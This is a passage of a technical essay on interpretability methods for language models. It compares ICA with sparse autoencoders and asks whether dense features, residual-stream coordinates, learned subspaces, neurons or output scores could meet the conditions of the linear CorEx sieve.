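Comparisons between ICA and SAEs on real language models have to use indirect measures. Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations for SAEs.

Sparse probing measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. For world news, for example, it selects the few features whose average activity differs most between world news articles and other articles, then trains a classifier on only those. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. Liu and Han split every ICA component into a positive and a negative half, which doubled the number of features available to the classifier.

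Chanin's audit suggests that sparse probing gives real but limited evidence of feature recovery. On SynthSAEBench, SAEs with better MCC scores usually did better at sparse probing. But when the classifier could use 16 features, nearly all the SAEs recognised single planted features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods with the same probing accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in how well they recover the features. Chanin also notes that Korznikov and colleagues found random-feature baselines that match trained SAEs on sparse probing.

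The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features most closely tied to one concept and measures the effect on classifiers for that concept and for others. If the features are good, removing them should affect only the intended concept. ICA did better than the public SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat ICA at larger numbers.

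This result is weak evidence. In Chanin's audit, the test's score correlated at −0.03 with MCC at the standard setting of ten features. When the test removed 50 or more features, the score fell as training continued, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. Chanin recommends not using the test at all. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem and say that the result should not be relied on by itself.

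They also found the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer for each ICA component. Most components had a moderate match. Among the 50 labelled components from GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity to the closest SAE direction ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, and an example near the middle had 0.44. If 30,000 SAE directions were evenly spread in 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to the closest one. The typical match is therefore well above chance, but few ICA components are copies of SAE features.

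An ICA component and its nearest SAE feature often also activate on the same inputs. The "after" component has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, which was the most active feature in the SAE on the component's strongest example. For the example components with the lowest similarity, the nearest SAE feature was inactive.

An ICA component without a close match in the SAE could be a feature that the SAE missed, a mixture of several features, or a chance result of the sample. Comparing it with the SAE cannot show which, because the SAE's directions are not fully reproducible. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that only about 30 percent of an SAE's features reappear when training starts from a different random seed. A component with no match in one SAE might therefore have a close match in another.

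## Where a network might meet the sieve's conditions

The linear sieve is unlikely to recover thousands of sparse features packed into a few hundred coordinates. Within a network, it is most likely to work on a small number of signals that are present on most tokens. ICA cannot separate those signals if they are close to Gaussian, but the sieve might, provided each signal affects many variables, few signals share a variable, and each variable is meaningful on its own.

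### Features that are active on many tokens

Researchers design sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that are rarely active, but trained SAEs often contain some features active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense features are an accident of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense signals therefore come from the model's activations.

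Most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent positive and negative values along one line. A Gaussian signal would appear as such a pair, with each feature active on up to half of the tokens.

Sun and colleagues found dense features that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group, and some control how confident the model's prediction is. In the last layer, 21 dense features each raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. These are 20 percent of the layer's dense features, so the layer has about 105 in total. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so there are far fewer dense signals than coordinates, as the sieve requires.

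The directions of these signals are still uncertain. Sun and colleagues warn that an SAE may learn dense directions that span the right subspace but differ from the model's own. Dense features are often active together, so mixtures of them reconstruct the activations as well as the originals do. This is the rotation problem again, and a sparsity penalty does little to solve it when the signals are dense.

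ICA can separate the signals if they are non-Gaussian, and being active on many tokens does not make a signal Gaussian. In a window of 1,024 tokens, position is uniformly distributed, so a signal proportional to position has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. If sentences ended at random, the distance from the last full stop would have an excess kurtosis of about 6. A feature that is either on or off has zero excess kurtosis, like a Gaussian, if it is on 21 percent of the time, but FastICA's log cosh measure would still detect it with a million activations.

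Sun and colleagues do not report the kurtosis of their dense features. The closest measurements come from Liu and Han, who found that ICA components that depend on more context tend to have lower kurtosis. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, 14 of the components with high-confidence labels needed more than five tokens of context on average, but 13 of these still had an excess kurtosis above 6, far from zero. A component for discussions of immigration policy had an excess kurtosis of 6.3, and one for references back to one of two alternatives had 9.8.

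Across the three models, 10 of the 150 labelled or inspected components had an excess kurtosis between −1.2 and 1.2. Only one had a high-confidence label, for phrases that give the time of an event. The smallest value, 0.2, is well above the sampling error, so none of these components is too close to Gaussian for ICA to detect. The search could still be slow or unreliable for them, because non-Gaussianity differs little from one direction to another.

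A nearly Gaussian component may be a sum of many sparse features that did not get their own components, rather than a dense feature. Sun and colleagues suggest that some dense SAE features may similarly be noisy combinations of sparse ones. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could run ICA inside the dense subspace alone and check whether it finds the same directions in different samples of text.

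Some dense directions may also lack a fixed meaning. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs whose two halves seemed to track different topics in different texts. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model along such directions and had a second language model judge which topic the output had moved towards. The second model found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text for comparison, and 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. Neither the sieve nor ICA could give such a direction a single label, even if they recovered it exactly.

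### Why the coordinates could be arbitrary

The sieve also needs meaningful variables, and the design of a transformer gives the coordinates of its residual stream no special role. Suppose that a layer reads the stream x through a matrix W, applies a nonlinear function f, and adds the result back through a matrix V:

x ← x + V f(Wx).

Now rotate the stream by Q, and replace W with WQᵀ and V with QV. The update becomes

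Qx + QV f(WQᵀQx) = Q(x + V f(Wx)).

The layer computes the same thing in rotated coordinates. If every other layer changes in the same way, along with the matrices that embed tokens and produce scores, the model's predictions do not change. This holds even though most models rescale the stream before each layer, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and the learned scale of each coordinate can be multiplied into W before the rotation.

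A linear sieve would produce different results for these two identical models. Its result could reflect the network only if training favours some coordinates over others.

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, makes training depend on the choice of coordinates. It divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's own gradients. At the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient component. For a gradient of (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates turn by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1), but in the new coordinates this is the direction of the original first axis. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction in both cases.

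*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this effect when fitting a matrix. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs made no difference to Adam's result, but a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Gradient descent gave the same result in both cases, apart from rounding. Across twelve problems, however, the rotation did not make Adam's fits systematically better or worse at recovery.

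*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 language model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a rotation of its parameters. The rotation mixed parameters from across the network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rotating the residual stream. Neither paper's result shows that features line up with coordinates.

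Liu and Han cite earlier findings that some coordinates in trained models have systematically large values and that a few tokens produce enormous activations. These extreme values could distort the sieve's results. Suppose two otherwise unrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, both jump to 100 on one token in a thousand. Their correlation becomes 0.91, and the sieve would extract a factor that marks the odd tokens. The sieve's optional first step, which makes each variable's distribution Gaussian, reduces that correlation to about 0.01. After this correction, unusual coordinates help the sieve only if they also carry different features.

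### How many coordinates a feature touches

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes the most direct argument that individual coordinates are meaningful, proposing that each one's sign carries meaning by itself. Nalagatla passed each token in the vocabulary through a model separately and recorded only the signs of the resulting activation. For a category such as animals, the method takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any other token by the share of those coordinates where its sign matches the category's.

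This worked for 175 categories in four language models. The average area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.975 and 0.993. The best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 in randomly initialised models and 0.76 to 0.84 after training.

The comparison shows that training creates the categories, but not that it aligns them with the coordinates. Matching signs also works in a randomly rotated basis, where two vectors at an angle θ agree on about 1 − θ/π of their signs. Vectors 60 degrees apart therefore agree on about two thirds of the signs, and perpendicular vectors on about half. With 2,560 coordinates, these shares vary by chance by only about one percentage point. The comparison lacks a control in which the trained model's activations are randomly rotated. If the original coordinates did clearly better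 than the rotated ones, that would be evidence that the categories are aligned with them.

Nalagatla also found that a small neural network classified tokens no better than logistic regression. Logistic regression can already use a rotated direction, because it can weight the coordinates in any proportions, so this comparison does not test the axes either.

The paper's figures are a better guide to how sparse the mixing is. To find features without labels, Nalagatla started from 1,500 random tokens, found the 20 nearest neighbours of each by matching signs, and kept the coordinates on which all the neighbours agreed. Each feature found this way covers hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

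A short calculation shows how few it should cover. For a weak correlation ρ, the sieve's reward for each variable is

−½ log(1 − ρ²) ≈ ½ρ² + ¼ρ⁴.

Suppose all features are equally strong and their loadings are uncorrelated. The sum of the squares is then the same for a true feature as for any mixture of features, so the choice between them depends on the fourth powers. These favour the true feature only if its loadings have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If a feature has loadings of equal size on a share q of the coordinates and zero on the rest, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square is 1/q. This ratio is 3 for a Gaussian, so the sieve favours the true features only if each one has nonzero loadings on less than a third of the coordinates.

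| Model | Coordinates | Coordinates per feature | Share (q) | 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 609 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 897 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 1,488 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 2,826 | 55% | 1.8 |

Only Gemma 3-4B is on the favourable side of the limit. The figures are a rough guide, because agreement in sign is not the same as a loading, and loadings of varying size would relax the limit. They are still far from the 2016 experiment, in which every variable had one source. In Qwen 3.5-4B, an average coordinate belongs to about 526 of the 1,500 features. Nalagatla reports that these features overlap by about 35 percent, the overlap expected of sets this size with randomly chosen coordinates.

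Interventions on the running models also suggest that features are spread across many coordinates. Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates and measured how far the scores of that category's tokens fell. The scores began to fall only when the flip covered more than about 200 to 500 coordinates.

The sieve needs each factor to influence many variables, and the coordinates meet that condition. Nalagatla treats them as independent because the signs of two coordinates share very little information, 0.0006 bits on average in Qwen 3.5-4B on ordinary text. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.045 between Gaussian variables. But a single factor behind all 2,560 coordinates could produce correlations of this size and explain 56 nats of total correlation. Linear CorEx recovered groups of variables from correlations only twice as large, so weak pairwise dependence does not by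 itself prevent recovery. Recovery is difficult here because hundreds of features contribute to each correlation.

### Subspaces instead of coordinates

If the original coordinates are not natural variables, a method could learn better ones. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn search for a rotation that splits the residual stream into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible. Their idea is that features are often mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both, so a network can put all its features for the previous token in one subspace and keep other kinds of information elsewhere.

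Their method rotates the activations, divides the coordinates into groups, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within every group. Points that lie close together have low entropy, so this tends to reduce the total correlation between groups, as the search for a rotation does in ICA. During training, it merges two groups if their mutual information remains high.

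In a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the features came in two sets of 20, and at most one feature from each set could be present at a time. The network put the two sets in perpendicular subspaces, and the method found both almost perfectly.

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier researchers had located in the network, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from an altered input and measured the effect on the output. The Gini coefficient then summarised how concentrated the effect was, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single subspace. The averages were:

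| How the space was divided | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA (two versions) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Learned subspaces | 0.71 |

The original coordinates did no better than a random rotation, which is the clearest evidence against running the sieve on the raw residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The test grouped neighbouring coordinates, and a better-chosen grouping might do better. But if each piece of information occupied only a few coordinates, even an arbitrary grouping would have concentrated it in a few groups. The comparison slightly favours the learned subspaces, because Huang and Hahn report the settings that did best on these same tests.

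The subspaces partly meet the sieve's conditions, because different kinds of information overlap less in them. In one layer of GPT-2, separate subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. But the method doesn't determine the axes inside a subspace. Rotating them changes no distances, so the method's objective stays the same, but the sieve's result would change.

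Features that exclude one another can also be invisible to the linear sieve. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, suppose each is present with probability p, but never at the same time as another. Their strengths are negatively correlated, with covariance −p². But the three directions sum to zero, so this term cancels in the activation. The covariance matrix is then 1.5p times the identity, which leaves no correlations for the linear sieve to use. The learned subspaces, which have at least 32 dimensions each in these experiments, would therefore be better starting points for a method that uses more than the covariance than for the linear sieve.

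### Neurons as variables

Neurons in a hidden layer have natural axes because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating their values before that function would change the result, and other weights generally cannot undo the change. Neurons are therefore not an arbitrary choice of variables for the sieve.

The study of handwritten digits by Kerby and colleagues used such variables. Besides deleting units, they used Linear CorEx to measure how much the units of a layer have in common. They trained ten pairs of networks with two hidden layers and ten pairs with three. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but one trained with dropout, which silences a random half of the units at each training step. Kerby and colleagues expected this to make the network store information in several places. For a cluster of images made up mostly of fours and nines,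 the first five factors explained the following total correlation:

| Network | Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| | 2 | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers | 1 | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| | 2 | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| | 3 | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the shared information in the later layers and slightly reduced it in the first. This part of the study measures redundancy and does not identify features. Still, it suggests that the sieve might work best on the later layers of networks trained with dropout, since dropout encourages the noisy copies that the 2016 experiments assumed.

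Other results in the study bear more directly on features. Kerby and colleagues trained a decoder to turn hidden activations back into images. Shifting the first-layer units tied to the leading factor changed the curve at the top left of the digit, which helps distinguish a four from a nine. Deleting the 80 second-layer units most closely tied to the leading factor, 40 percent of the layer, again lowered accuracy mainly on clusters with fours and nines. The second factor was less selective. Deleting its first-layer units also lowered accuracy on clusters of sixes, while deleting its second-layer units had little effect on any cluster.

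These tests still do not isolate single features. The variables also included the network's scores for the ten digits, to make the factors easier to interpret, so the method had some information about the classes. The problem was much smaller than in a language model, with about 200 units per layer and a handful of factors.

Some tests on artificial data used two well-separated clusters with entirely different groups of related variables. Linear CorEx recovered these groups with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.60 when fitted to all the data and 0.90 when fitted to each cluster separately. This advantage disappeared when the two clusters had the same centre, because clustering could not separate them. Text is varied enough that a sieve for a language model might also need to be fitted to each cluster separately.

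In language models, features seem to overlap in the neurons too. Nalagatla found that the signs of neuron activations identify categories about as well as the signs of the residual stream do, again using many neurons per category. The paper also reports that in Qwen 3.5-4B, a vote among the 200 neurons most similar to a feature matched 79 percent of the feature's sign pattern. This is weak evidence for an organised group of neurons, because a vote among the 200 best matches from 9,216 sets of random signs would match about 87 percent of a pattern of that length. The evidence from single neurons is better, since 6 percent of the features had a neuron that matched more than 70 percent of the pattern, and none did with random weights.

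### Heads, layers and output scores

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, are also separate by design. But each head produces a vector, so a researcher would first have to reduce that vector to a single number, such as its length. A factor would then describe which heads are active together, but not the direction of a feature in the residual stream.

Repeating the measurement at several layers looks more promising, because the stream carries information forward. Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace of Gemma 2 2B stays similar from layer 10 to layer 22, which would provide thirteen readings of each dense signal. But the sieve assumes that each copy of a source has its own independent noise, and the stream would repeat the other features along with the signal. More layers would therefore add variables without adding zeros to the mixing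 matrix.

The first-letter features suggest a better set of variables, the model's output scores. Gemma has one score for each of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and each score has a clear meaning. A signal for the first letter R would affect many scores, but it would hardly overlap with the signals for other letters because each token has only one first letter. Of the situations considered here, this is the closest to the 2016 experiment.

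It would still differ from that experiment in some ways. Sun and colleagues found several features for some letters, such as one for tokens that begin with "b" and another for "br", so the effects of these features overlap. Topic and grammar also change the scores. The sieve assumes independent noise, but all 256,000 scores are computed from the same 2,304 coordinates, so their remaining variation is shared. But the experiment would have a known answer, because anyone can check a token's first letter. No published study appears to have tried it.
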